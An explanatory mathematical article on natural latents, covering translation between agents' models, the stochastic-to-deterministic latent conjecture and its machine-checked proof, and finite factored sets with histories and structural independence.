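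Grouping also makes each observable more informative. Suppose the die has two outcomes, every bias is equally likely, and the latent is the outcome that the die favours. This latent has an entropy of 1 bit. The table shows how uncertain we remain about it after seeing one observable, and how uncertain we could remain after seeing Bob's latent if his is an exact mediator.

| How the 1,000 rolls are divided | Uncertainty given one observable (bits) | Bound given Bob's latent (bits) |
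|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single rolls | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 groups of 500 | 0.058 | 0.12 |

For single rolls, the bound is larger than the entropy of the latent, so it is uninformative. When the rolls are grouped into two halves, the bound implies that Bob's latent almost determines which outcome the die favours.

Having many observables is not a problem if each one is informative by itself. In another example from Wentworth and Lorell, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bike, and the latent is the bike's colour. If every patch reveals the colour, one can apply the theorem to any two patches and ignore the rest.

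### Must the agents make the same predictions?

In the example of the million-bit channel, two agents who disagreed about whether the channel worked had very different natural latents.

A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that realistic agents would end up in this position, because someone with two incompatible hypotheses normally keeps a separate picture of the world for each instead of blending them. Keeping them separate works very well in this example. The latent can be the transmitted message if the channel works, and the word "broken" if it doesn't. For both agents, this latent is an exact mediator, and each observable leaves less than 10^−13 bits of uncertainty about it. One agent expects a message and the other expects "broken", but they can use the same variable. It is unclear how far this generalizes, since it requires both agents to have thought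 of the same hypotheses.

For agents who are much closer together, a limited guarantee follows from the theorem. Suppose that their probabilities for any event differ by at most δ, and that Alice's latent is exactly natural in her model and has k possible values. In Bob's model, f1(X1) and f2(X2) may then differ, but only with probability at most δ. Fano's inequality, a standard result about the errors people make when guessing one variable from another, turns this into a bound for small δ:

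H(f1(X1)|M) ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂(k − 1)

Here M is Bob's latent, an exact mediator in his model, and h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. If δ is 0.01 and Alice's latent has two values, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. A KL divergence of about 0.0003 bits is small enough to ensure this. But if her latent is a message of a million bits, the same δ allows about 10,000 bits of uncertainty. Small disagreements therefore matter much less for simple concepts than for very detailed ones. In the channel example, δ is almost 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

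Other suggestions change the comparison between the agents. The same reader proposed a distance measure that accounts for what happens when an agent intervenes in the world, arguing that similar concepts should lead to similar actions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also raises the possibility of defining natural latents over a single true distribution of the environment, which both agents try to learn. Neither idea comes with a theorem there.

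#### A version without probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* avoids the problem by replacing probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In this version, each observable is a string, and a latent is a piece of code that the descriptions of several strings have in common. The two conditions become:

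- **Mediation:** the latent, together with a separate remainder for each string, is close to the shortest description of all the strings.
- **Redundancy:** for each string, the latent and some remainder are close to the shortest description of that string alone.

If one latent meets the mediation condition and another meets the redundancy condition, a short program can compute the redundant latent from the mediating one. The program's length is at most on the order of the two errors plus the logarithm of the data's complexity. If the agents use different programming languages, the errors also include the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

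The agents no longer need to agree on probabilities, but they do need to see the same strings. A reader of the post noted that it contains no rigorous example of such a latent. The reader suggested, without a full proof, that a single program run on many long random inputs should be a natural latent over its outputs.

### Must the agents divide the world in the same way?

Dividing the same observations differently can give a different natural latent. Suppose each of four lamps is equally likely to be on or off. Lamps 1 and 2 always match, lamps 3 and 4 always match, and the two pairs are independent.

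| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps 1 and 3 | Lamps 2 and 4 | The states of both pairs (2 bits) |
| Lamps 1, 2 and 3 | Lamp 4 | The state of the second pair (1 bit) |
| Lamps 1 and 2 | Lamps 3 and 4 | A constant (0 bits) |

Agents who agree on every probability can therefore have different natural latents. If Alice uses the division in the first row and Bob uses the one in the last, Bob needs no latent to explain his observables, and Alice's latent has no counterpart in his model.

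Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division. They usually picture the two observables as separated in space or time, although the proof doesn't require this. They also suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* illustrates the difficulty with a customer in a foreign bar who points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender has to work out what kind of drink the customer means. If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, the customer may get the wrong one. The post assumes that the customer and bartender already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which it calls its "most egregious simplification".

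Given that assumption, the post shows how they could arrive at the same categories. Both try to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups are independent. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because drinks that share information must go in the same group and independent drinks must go in different ones. A few sorting mistakes matter little, since any two drinks in a group are enough to identify its latent.

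But drinks of different kinds do share information, such as the fact that they are all liquids in containers. The groups can be independent only given background knowledge that the customer and bartender already share. The post's best guess is that natural latents organize most of this knowledge too, in which case the two would first have to agree on those latents. One reader also objected that people choose categories partly based on what they care about. A customer who can't drink alcohol has a reason to sort drinks by alcohol content, whatever their statistics.

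### Must Bob's latent explain all the dependence?

Bob's latent must be a mediator in his own model, meaning that the observables are independent given the latent under that model. The latent doesn't have to correspond to anything real. Wentworth and Lorell justify the mediator requirement on the grounds that people usually aim for it when they build a generative model.

But Bob could also predict X2 directly from X1, without any latent. This is the same as using a constant as his latent, so the mediation error is all the information the observables share. In the four-by-four table, that is 1 bit, which is also the entropy of the label "low" or "high". The bound therefore allows his latent to contain no information about Alice's, which is true of a constant. More generally, if his latent leaves d bits of dependence unexplained and Alice's latent is an exact redund, his latent can lack at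 most d bits of the information in hers.

The same assumption limits how far scientists can apply the theorem to future theories. Wentworth and Lorell propose that a scientist can protect a concept against later changes of theory by making it a natural latent between two parts of the world. This works if the old theory predicted those two parts correctly and the new theory's latents explain all the dependence between them. If the new theory instead predicts one part directly from the other, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concept will carry over.

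### A translation that exists and one that someone can find

If all the assumptions hold, some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's. In the exact case, we can compute Alice's latent by fixing Bob's latent at its current value, sampling X1 from his model, and applying Alice's function f1 to the sample. Every sample gives the same answer. If the errors are small, the most common answer among many samples will usually be right.

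To follow this recipe, someone has to know which variables in Bob's model form his latent and be able to run the model with those variables held fixed. In a large neural network, the only obvious mediator may be a vast collection of activations, and the theorem doesn't imply that any single activation or small group of activations corresponds to Alice's latent. Similarly, if Bob models a gas by tracking every molecule, the positions and velocities determine the temperature, but no variable in his model has to represent it.

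According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the hard and valuable version of interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside) is a faithful mapping between the structures in a human mind and those in a network. Natural latents show when such a mapping must exist, but someone still has to find the structures in both the mind and the network. Wentworth and Lorell likewise claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

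The translation can also be very hard to compute. If Bob stored the label "low" or "high" under public-key encryption, the encrypted text would determine the label, so the conditional entropy would be zero. But someone who had the text without the key or the rest of Bob's model might need an impractical amount of time to recover the label. The version based on program length guarantees a short program for the translation, but a short program can take extremely long to run, and no general method can find the shortest descriptions on which the latents depend.

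## From noisy latents to deterministic ones

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones translate better between models. Wentworth and Lorell can guarantee that Bob's latent fully determines Alice's only if Alice's is deterministic. It would be convenient if a similar deterministic natural latent existed whenever a stochastic one did.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example. Suppose the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose bumps. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic version would be a single fact, whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. Another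 reader noticed that this works only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature.

### What a latent can gain by being random

In the exact case, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, the block label is a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, so that if all three stochastic errors are at most ε, some deterministic natural latent has errors of roughly ε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would have accepted a bound of 2ε or 3ε, provided that it held for large errors as well as small ones.

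The problem is simpler in terms of total errors. Let S(Λ) be the total under the stochastic definition and D(Λ) the total under the deterministic one:

S(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

D(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

The uncertainty H(Λ|X1) consists of the part that X2 would remove, I(Λ;X2|X1), and the part that would remain, H(Λ|X1,X2). The same is true with the observables exchanged, so

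D(Λ) = S(Λ) + 2H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the latent's own randomness, counted twice. It is zero when the latent is a function of the two observables, so the two totals are then equal. The conjecture therefore means that making a latent random can't reduce its total error very much.

It can certainly reduce it a little. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy that is wrong 11% of the time. X1 and X2 share 0.50 bits of information, and each leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other. The table compares three latents. When X1 and X2 agree, the "random vote" takes their common value with 95% probability and the opposite value with 5% probability. When they disagree, it flips a fair coin.

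| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error given X1 | Redundancy error given X2 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The random vote | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.275 |

No function of the two bits has a total below 0.50. The four possible pairs form a cycle, 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, in which each step changes only one bit. A function that isn't constant must change value somewhere in the cycle and return to its starting value by the end, so it changes on at least two of the four steps. Each change adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors, because someone who sees only the bit that stayed the same can't tell which of the two values the function has. Randomness therefore reduces the total by a factor of 1.82 in this example.

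### The proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025 and closed the bounty. They claimed that the deterministic errors would be at most 9ε. Their proof had two main steps:

1. **Resampling.** Replace the latent Λ with a new one, Λ′, by looking only at X2 and drawing a value from the distribution of Λ given X2. X1 then has no further bearing on Λ′ once X2 is known, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other conditions should still hold approximately.
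2. **Merging values.** Improve the new latent until it is Pareto-optimal, which means that none of its three errors can fall without another rising. The equations for such an optimum imply that if two values of the latent can occur with the same value of X2, then merging them does no harm. After all these mergers, X2 determines the latent.

The second step depends on the first. When Wentworth and Lorell optimized latents numerically without making one redundancy condition exact, the results often lacked the structure that allows the mergers.

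The resampling step came from a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It claims that if both of a latent's redundancy errors are at most ε, the remaining error after resampling is at most 9ε. The argument first reduces the problem to very small errors. If one replaces a latent with an uninformative blank 99% of the time, all of its errors become 100 times smaller, and their ratios stay the same. A counterexample with large errors would therefore yield one with tiny errors. The post then replaces the KL divergence, for tiny errors, with twice the squared Hellinger distance:

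D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The Hellinger distance, like ordinary distance, satisfies the triangle inequality. Three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2), lead from the resampled latent's distribution to the one that would satisfy the second redundancy condition, so the distance between these two distributions is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025, after about 20 hours of working through the proof as practice. The approximation is good when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome. A small KL divergence doesn't ensure this, and blanking out the latent doesn't help, because it shrinks both probabilities by the same factor. If P gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that Q does, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however rare the outcome is. If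 P gives it a million times the probability, the true divergence is 6.4 times the approximation.

A machine with an unreliable alarm shows how resampling itself goes wrong. Let X1 and the latent both be whether the machine has a fault, and let X2 be whether the alarm sounds. The alarm sounds at every fault, and faults and false alarms each have a probability of one in a trillion.

- Before resampling, X1 determines the latent. X2 leaves one bit of uncertainty when the alarm sounds, which happens two times in a trillion, so the redundancy error is two trillionths of a bit.
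- After resampling, the latent is a coin flip whenever the alarm sounds and "no fault" otherwise. Someone who knows that there is no fault would now be astonished to learn that the latent is "fault", unless they had also heard the alarm. On average, the alarm gives them about 20 trillionths of a bit about the latent.

The error has grown by a factor of ten, which is more than nine, and this factor increases without limit as faults become rarer. Lorell helped strengthen Gillen and Harwood's own counterexamples to reach the same conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier seen numerical results that violated their bound, but had attributed them to rounding errors.

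The alarm example shows only that resampling can't be relied on to find a good deterministic latent. Such a latent does exist in the example, because the original latent is already a function of X1, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture.

Lorell's first repair, at the end of October 2025, was to measure the errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The square root of this divergence obeys the triangle inequality, as distances do, so the argument by short steps is valid. He proved that each error after resampling is at most five times the total of the original errors. But mutual information and conditional entropy are based on the KL divergence, so this result couldn't simply replace the broken step in a proof about bits.

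### Partial results

While looking for a proof of their own, Gillen and Harwood found a general limit on how bad the best deterministic latent can be. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out that two simple latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2). A copy of one observable mediates exactly, and its total error is the uncertainty that the other observable leaves about it. So some deterministic latent always has a total error of at most

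min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

The argument about going round the four pairs shows that this is the best possible for the noisy copy. The copy is better when fewer than 11% of the bits are wrong, and above that, the constant is. Harwood also found that for weakly related observables, the constant is at a local minimum even among random latents, so adding a little randomness doesn't help. For the noisy copy, this begins when a quarter of the bits are wrong.

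To prove the conjecture this way, one would also have to show that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum. A comment on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood's report of January 2026, shows that this is impossible in general. Two strings of 2,000 random bits can have identical first halves and independent second halves. The shared half is then an exact natural latent, with zero error, even though the mutual information and both conditional entropies are 1,000 bits.

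Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof for two binary observables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The latent that seemed best in numerical searches was the random vote with its error rate adjusted to the observables, and they derived a formula for it. They proved that no small change improves this latent, but they did not rule out that an entirely different one is better. The largest ratio between the best deterministic and best stochastic totals was about 1.818. It occurs almost exactly where the constant and the copy tie, as in the table above.

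Their searches over other pairs of binary observables found nothing worse. For observables with three values, the largest credible ratios were around 1.79, although the search often got stuck on latents that weren't the best. This was decent evidence for the conjecture in small cases, but weaker evidence for large observables, where a random latent might have many more ways to gain an advantage.

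### Lorell's theorem

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that holds for observables of any finite size. It states that there is a constant C such that, for any distribution over two finite observables, some function f satisfies

D(f(X1,X2)) ≤ C · S(Λ) for every latent Λ

Written out, with F standing for f(X1,X2), this is

I(X1;X2|F) + H(F|X1) + H(F|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

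Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. The constant doesn't depend on how many values the observables can take, and the same function f works for every stochastic latent. If each of a latent's three stochastic errors is at most ε, the total deterministic error of F is at most 3 × 1771 × ε = 5,313ε.

Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every logical step. He considered a prose version unfit for human readers and did not publish one. He called the constant provisional and said his numerical tests suggested a true value of about 1.84.

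The size of C matters for translation. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, it leaves at most D(F) bits of uncertainty about F. Suppose Alice has found a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves at most 1.8 bits of uncertainty about F, which is no help if F is a yes-or-no fact. With C = 2, the bound would be 0.002 bits.

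The theorem also says nothing useful unless C times the stochastic error is less than I(X1;X2), because a constant always achieves that much.

### Checks and improvements

A reader objected that a machine-written proof may establish something other than what its author intended. Lean's kernel checks that the steps are valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement has the right meaning. One commenter had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. Lorell's proof also proves that version, with a little code to connect the two. The commenter then ran the result through a stricter checker designed to resist cheating. This is the strongest of the reported checks, since neither the statement nor the verification relied on a language model. Another commenter read the definitions and found them correct.

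The later constants come from commenters, not from Lorell's post. One lowered C to 698 with the help of Anthropic's model Fable. Another reported that Claude Opus 5 had rebuilt this proof from a clean copy and found no gaps, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The lowest value in the discussion is 96, but nobody reported a similar check for it. With C = 96, the guarantee in Alice's example improves from 1.8 bits to about 0.1 bits.

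In the other direction, a commenter published code for an example in which the ratio is at least 1.948, so Lorell's estimate of 1.84 is too low. If both results are correct, the smallest possible constant is between about 1.95 and 96. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. As one commenter argued, a proof with a constant close to the true value would probably also be more informative, because a very loose proof can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the problem's structure.

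In the same discussion, a commenter proved in Lean, mainly with GPT-5.6, that the result extends to any number of observables. The constant in this version depends on the number of observables. The proof first covered only the weaker form of redundancy, in which one can ignore any single observable. The commenter later extended it to the stronger form, in which each observable alone is enough, and to every case in between.

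### Why the theorem adds the errors together

The theorem limits only the total error, so the function F may have a much larger mediation error than the stochastic latent it replaces. One commenter wanted a stronger result, in which F explains at least as much of the dependence between the observables as the original latent does, and only the redundancy errors grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample, which another commenter posted.

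Take the noisy copy again, and let q be the probability that X2 is wrong. The latent V reveals X1 with probability λ and is otherwise blank, regardless of the observables. Its errors are:

- **Mediation:** (1 − λ) I(X1;X2), because V explains all the dependence when it reveals X1 and none when it is blank.
- **Redundancy given X1:** 0, because X2 can't help someone who knows X1 to predict V.
- **Redundancy given X2:** λh(q), because h(q) bits of uncertainty about X1 remain given X2, and V reveals X1 with probability λ.

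We now want a function of the two bits whose mediation error is no larger than V's. A constant fails because its mediation error is the full I(X1;X2). Any other function changes its value on at least two of the four steps round the pairs, and each change adds h(q)/2 to the total redundancy error, so the total is at least h(q). A copy of X1 has a total of exactly h(q). The smallest total redundancy error among the permitted functions is therefore 1/λ times V's. This factor is 100 when λ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

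V uses a coin flip to switch between two deterministic latents, the copy and the constant, so each of its errors is a weighted average of theirs. A function of the observables has to be either the copy or the constant. Switching can't bring the total error below the smaller of their two totals, because an average is never less than the smaller value, so the example is compatible with Lorell's theorem.

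It also depends on an exact limit. If 10% of the bits are wrong, X1 and X2 share 0.531 bits. Allowing F an extra 0.01 bits of mediation error then makes the constant acceptable once λ is below about 0.019, so the factor never exceeds 53. If F may instead have twice V's mediation error, the constant is acceptable whenever λ is at most one half, so the factor never exceeds 2. The commenter who proposed the stronger result accepted the counterexample and began work on a weaker version.

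### Finding the deterministic latent

Lorell's theorem guarantees that F exists but gives no practical way to compute it. For finite observables, one could in principle try every function, since only the way it groups the possible pairs of values matters. Two bits allow only 15 groupings, but two observables with four values each have 16 pairs and more than 10 billion groupings. Two batches of 500 coin flips have 251,001 pairs even if one records only the number of heads in each, which is far too many for an exhaustive search. Lorell listed a constructive proof among the results he would still like to have.

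The stochastic latent Λ can help find F. By the argument behind the translation theorem, the uncertainty about F given Λ is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(F|X1) + H(F|X2), which is at most (C + 1) · S(Λ). If this bound is small, F is nearly a function of Λ, so one can look for F by grouping values of Λ.

That was also an early idea for proving the conjecture. In a reader's example, someone picks one of 32 coins with different biases, labelled in order of bias with five binary digits, and flips it 200 times, then another 200 times. Each batch of flips is good evidence about the first digit and much weaker evidence about the last. Dropping digits lowers the redundancy errors but raises the mediation error, so one would have to prove that a good stopping point always exists, and nobody found a rule that works in general.

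Another proposal was to look for a function whose entropy equals the information that Λ carries about the pair of observables, and which shares as much information with each observable as Λ does. Such a function would have the same three errors as Λ, because each stochastic error depends only on these quantities and I(X1;X2). But it doesn't always exist. There is none for the random vote, because no function of those two bits has a total error below 0.50.

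For a familiar latent, simple rounding can give a much smaller error than the theorem guarantees. In the gas example, two distant regions share about 20 bits of information about the temperature. The best latent of the usual bell-curve kind, an average of the two regions' estimates plus some noise, has a total stochastic error of 0.62 bits. Rounding the first region's estimate to about 7 millionths of a degree instead gives a mediation error of 0.50 bits and a redundancy error of 0.75 bits. The total, 1.25 bits, is only about twice that of the noisy latent. With C = 96, the theorem's upper bound on the error is 60 bits, which is worse than using a constant. The bound would be informative here only if the theorem held with C below about 32.

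### The largest approximate redund

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty, of $500 plus a further $500, on whether an approximately deterministic maximal redund always exists. Such a redund would capture everything any other redund reveals about the observables. Unlike a natural latent, it wouldn't have to explain all the dependence between the observables, so it could exist in many cases where no good natural latent does.

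With exact redundancy the answer is yes, because the label of the connected piece in Gács and Körner's construction is always the largest redund. Any number of exact redunds can be combined into one, since an observable that determines each of them determines them all. When approximate redunds are combined, their errors add up. Suppose X1 is a string of a million random bits, and X2 is a copy in which each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Each bit of X1 by itself is a redund with an error of only 0.00002 bits, but all of them together have an error of about 21 bits.

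Lorell's theorem solves only part of this problem. If two observables have a good enough stochastic natural latent, they also have a good deterministic one, which nearly determines every other redund. If they have no such stochastic latent, the theorem gives no reason to expect a maximal redund. A reader asked in August 2026 whether there had been progress on redunds, and the reply discussed only the proof of the new theorem.

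## Factored sets: dependence, independence and order from a product structure

The natural latent of the four lamps depended on how we divided the lamps into observables. Finite factored sets start from a set of possible worlds and the different ways to write it as a product, without assuming such a division.

### Partitions and factorizations

As before, a partition sorts a set into groups, called parts, and so defines a variable. The trivial partition has only one part and corresponds to a constant.

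A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions that work like coordinates. For any choice of one part from each partition, exactly one element belongs to all the chosen parts. For example, the ranks and files of a chessboard form a factorization of its 64 squares, because every rank crosses every file in exactly one square. The ranks and the two colours don't form a factorization, because each rank has four white squares. Garrabrant treats partitions and factorizations as counterparts, where a partition presents a set as a sum of its parts and a factorization presents it as a product.

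The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has fifteen partitions but only four factorizations. The table lists the four factorizations, with a slash between the parts of each partition. In the last column, the four numbers stand for the outcomes of two coin flips, where 0 is tails-tails, 1 is tails-heads, 2 is heads-tails and 3 is heads-heads.

| Partitions in the factorization | Meaning for two coins |
|---|---|
| {0} / {1} / {2} / {3} | The complete outcome |
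| {0,1} / {2,3} and {0,2} / {1,3} | The first coin and the second coin |
| {0,1} / {2,3} and {0,3} / {1,2} | The first coin and whether the coins match |
| {0,2} / {1,3} and {0,3} / {1,2} | The second coin and whether the coins match |

The factorization in the top row has a single partition, which puts each outcome in its own part. Every set with at least two elements has a factorization of this kind. The other three factorizations arrange the four outcomes in a two-by-two square and differ in which outcome is diagonally opposite 0.

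The number of elements equals the product of the numbers of parts in the factors, so a set of prime size has only one factorization, whose single factor puts each element in its own part. For other sizes the count grows quickly, from 61 factorizations for a set of six elements to 1,681 for eight and more than 13 million for twelve. Sixty of the 61 are the different ways to arrange six elements in a two-by-three grid, ignoring the order of rows and columns. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers, and added one in April 2021.

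### Factored spaces

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, restate the theory in terms of coordinates. A factored space Ω is a finite set of points of the form

Ω = Ω1 × Ω2 × … × Ωn

Each Ωi is a factor, and the background variable Ui is the i-th coordinate of a point. Together, the background variables identify the point, so every other variable is a function of them. A probability distribution factorizes over the space if the background variables are independent under it, which means the probability of a point is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates.

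A factored space model combines a factored space with a map from its points to the possible observations. It models a given distribution over the observations if some factorizing distribution on the space produces that distribution through the map. Several points may map to the same observation, so the model can contain distinctions that nobody observes. Every distribution has at least one such model, because a space with a single factor places no restriction on the probabilities. A model is informative only if it has more structure than a single factor.

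Alice's and Bob's accounts of the sealed box both fit this format. Alice's space has three factors: which coin the box picks, whether the first flip shows that coin's usual side, and whether the second flip does. Bob's has two: the value in the memory cell, and whether the second result repeats or reverses it. Alice's eight points and Bob's four map to the same four pairs of results, with the same probabilities.

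### History, independence and time

The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that fixes the value of X. A constant has an empty history, and the history of a background variable contains only its own factor.

It isn't obvious that a smallest set exists, since two different sets might both fix X. But in that case the factors common to both sets also fix it:

1. Suppose that the factors in J fix X, and that the factors in K fix it too. Take any two points that agree on the factors common to J and K.
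2. Build a third point that copies the first point on J and the second point everywhere else. The space contains this hybrid, because a product contains every combination of coordinates.
3. The hybrid agrees with the first point on J, so they have the same value of X. It agrees with the second point on K, so they have the same value of X as well.
4. The two original points therefore have the same value of X, and the common factors are enough to fix it.

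A pair of variables (X, Y) depends on every factor that either of them depends on, so H(X,Y) is the union of H(X) and H(Y).

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. X is structurally before Y if H(Y) contains H(X), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains at least one other factor. One reason to call this relation time is that someone who learns the background variables one by one, in any order, can always work out X no later than Y.

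Structural time can also be defined using only structural independence. X is before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. If H(X) contained a factor outside H(Y), the background variable for that factor would be structurally independent of Y but not of X. Garrabrant considers this definition a natural way to think about time even outside the theory.

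Structural time differs from clock time. If someone flips one coin on Monday and another on Friday, neither flip is structurally before the other. And if X is a function of Y, then X is before Y in structural time, even if someone calculates X from Y a week later.

#### Two coins and their XOR

Let U1 and U2 be two coin flips, each with the value 0 or 1. Their XOR (exclusive or) is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

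| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| U1 | {1} |
| U2 | {2} |
| XOR | {1, 2} |
| The pair (U1, U2) | {1, 2} |

The history of the XOR contains both factors, because turning over either coin changes the XOR's value. U1 and U2 are structurally independent, and neither is before the other. Each is strictly before the XOR and structurally dependent on it. The XOR and the pair have the same history, so each is weakly before the other, although the pair contains more information.

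The XOR can be statistically independent of U1 even though U1 is part of its history. Let q be the probability that U2 is 1. The XOR is then 1 with probability q if U1 is 0, and with probability 1 − q if U1 is 1. These probabilities are equal only if q is one half, so the XOR gives no information about U1 when U2 is fair.

Any bias in U2 removes this independence. If U1 is fair and U2 lands on 1 with probability 51%, then U1 and the XOR share about 0.0003 bits of information, and detecting the dependence would take roughly 10,000 pairs of flips. Garrabrant and colleagues also use a 51% coin to make this point, but they bias U1, which leaves U1 and the XOR independent as long as U2 is fair. By contrast, U1 and U2 are independent under every distribution that factorizes over the space.

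All of these relations depend on the choice of factorization. If the factors are instead U1 and the XOR, those two variables have disjoint histories, and U2 comes after both because its history contains both factors. Two fair coins are compatible with all four factorizations in the table above. If both coins are biased (but not certain to land one way), only two factorizations remain compatible: the one into the two coins and the one with a single factor that separates all four outcomes. These differences make it possible to infer order from probabilities.

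#### The box and the order of its results

The two models of the sealed box agree that the results depend on each other but not on which comes first.

| Model | History of the first result | History of the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Choice of coin, first flip | Choice of coin, second flip |
| Bob's | Memory cell | Memory cell, repeat or reverse |

The histories share a factor in both models. The first result is strictly before the second in Bob's model, but neither is before the other in Alice's.

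#### Bayes nets as factored spaces

Garrabrant and colleagues turn any Bayes net into a factored space by creating a separate factor for each node and each combination of values its parents can have. Each factor holds the value the node would take in that case. For the graph X1 → X2 with two-valued nodes, this gives three factors: the value of X1, the value of X2 if X1 is 0, and the value of X2 if X1 is 1. The history of X1 contains only its own factor, and the history of X2 contains all three.

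For the nodes of the graph, structural independence is then equivalent to d-separation, and one node is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other. But variables that aren't nodes also have histories, such as whether two nodes have the same value.

### Histories after learning an event

New information can make independent factors dependent. If we learn that the two coins agree, only the points 00 and 11 remain. Each coin's value then determines the other's, so a definition of history that ignored this would give wrong answers.

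Given an event C, a set of factors J generates a variable X if it meets two conditions:

- Within C, the factors in J fix the value of X.
- J splits C into a product. This means that every combination of values that the factors in J take somewhere in C occurs in C together with every combination that the remaining factors take somewhere in C.

The conditional history H(X|C) is the smallest set of factors that generates X given C. If we condition on nothing, C is the whole space. Every set of factors splits the whole space, so the requirement that the set split C has no effect.

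In the example, U1 and U2 each take both values within the event, so if {1} split the event, all four combinations would belong to it. Only 00 and 11 do, so the only sets that split the event are the empty set and {1, 2}. The empty set doesn't fix either coin, so each coin has the history {1, 2}.

The example also shows why the second condition is needed. Within the event, the coins agree, so either factor alone fixes U1. But {1} and {2} are disjoint, and the empty set doesn't fix U1, so without the second condition there would be no smallest set. Assigning {1} to U1 and {2} to U2 would make the histories disjoint even though the two coins always match within the event.

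X and Y are structurally independent given a variable Z if H(X|z) and H(Y|z) are disjoint for every value z of Z. The two coins are not structurally independent given their XOR, which is the collider pattern from Bayes nets. Given either value of the XOR, both coins have the history {1, 2}.

Alice's model of the box passes the test given her latent. Once she knows which coin the box picked, the history of each result contains only its own flip, so the choice of coin is a mediator no matter how biased the coins are.

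The history of a variable can also differ from one value of Z to another. Suppose coin 1 decides which of coins 2 and 3 Alice flips, and Bob flips the other. If coin 1 lands heads, Alice flips coin 2, so the history of her result is {2} and the history of Bob's is {3}. If it lands tails, they swap coins, and the histories are {3} and {2}. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so the results are structurally independent given coin 1. Without conditioning on coin 1, both histories contain all three factors. If coins 2 and 3 have different biases, Alice's result is then evidence about which coin she flipped, and so about Bob's result.

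### The fundamental theorem

The central result of the theory connects these histories to probabilities. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if

P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z)

for all values x, y and z, under every distribution P that factorizes over the space. The equation is ordinary conditional independence, written without division so that it still makes sense when z has probability zero.

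#### Why disjoint histories imply independence

This direction, soundness, follows from the product structure. For a value z of Z, let J be the history of X given z. J splits the event Z = z, so the remaining factors split it too. The history of Y given z is disjoint from J, so the remaining factors contain it and therefore determine Y within the event.

Four probabilities are then enough for the calculation:

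- j is the probability that the factors in J take values that can occur when Z = z.
- r is the same probability for the remaining factors.
- a is the probability that the factors in J take values that can occur when Z = z and that make X equal x.
- b is the probability that the remaining factors take values that can occur when Z = z and that make Y equal y.

The factors are independent, so

P(z) = jr, P(x, z) = ar, P(y, z) = jb and P(x, y, z) = ab

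Both sides of the equation in the theorem are then equal to a × b × j × r.

#### Why independence everywhere implies disjoint histories

The opposite direction, completeness, is harder. It depends on the fact that conditional independence is an equation between polynomials in the probabilities of the factors' values. For the coins, let p0 and p1 be the probabilities that U1 is 0 and 1, and let q0 and q1 be the same for U2. Then

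P(U1 = 1, XOR = 0) − P(U1 = 1) P(XOR = 0) = p0 p1 (q1 − q0)

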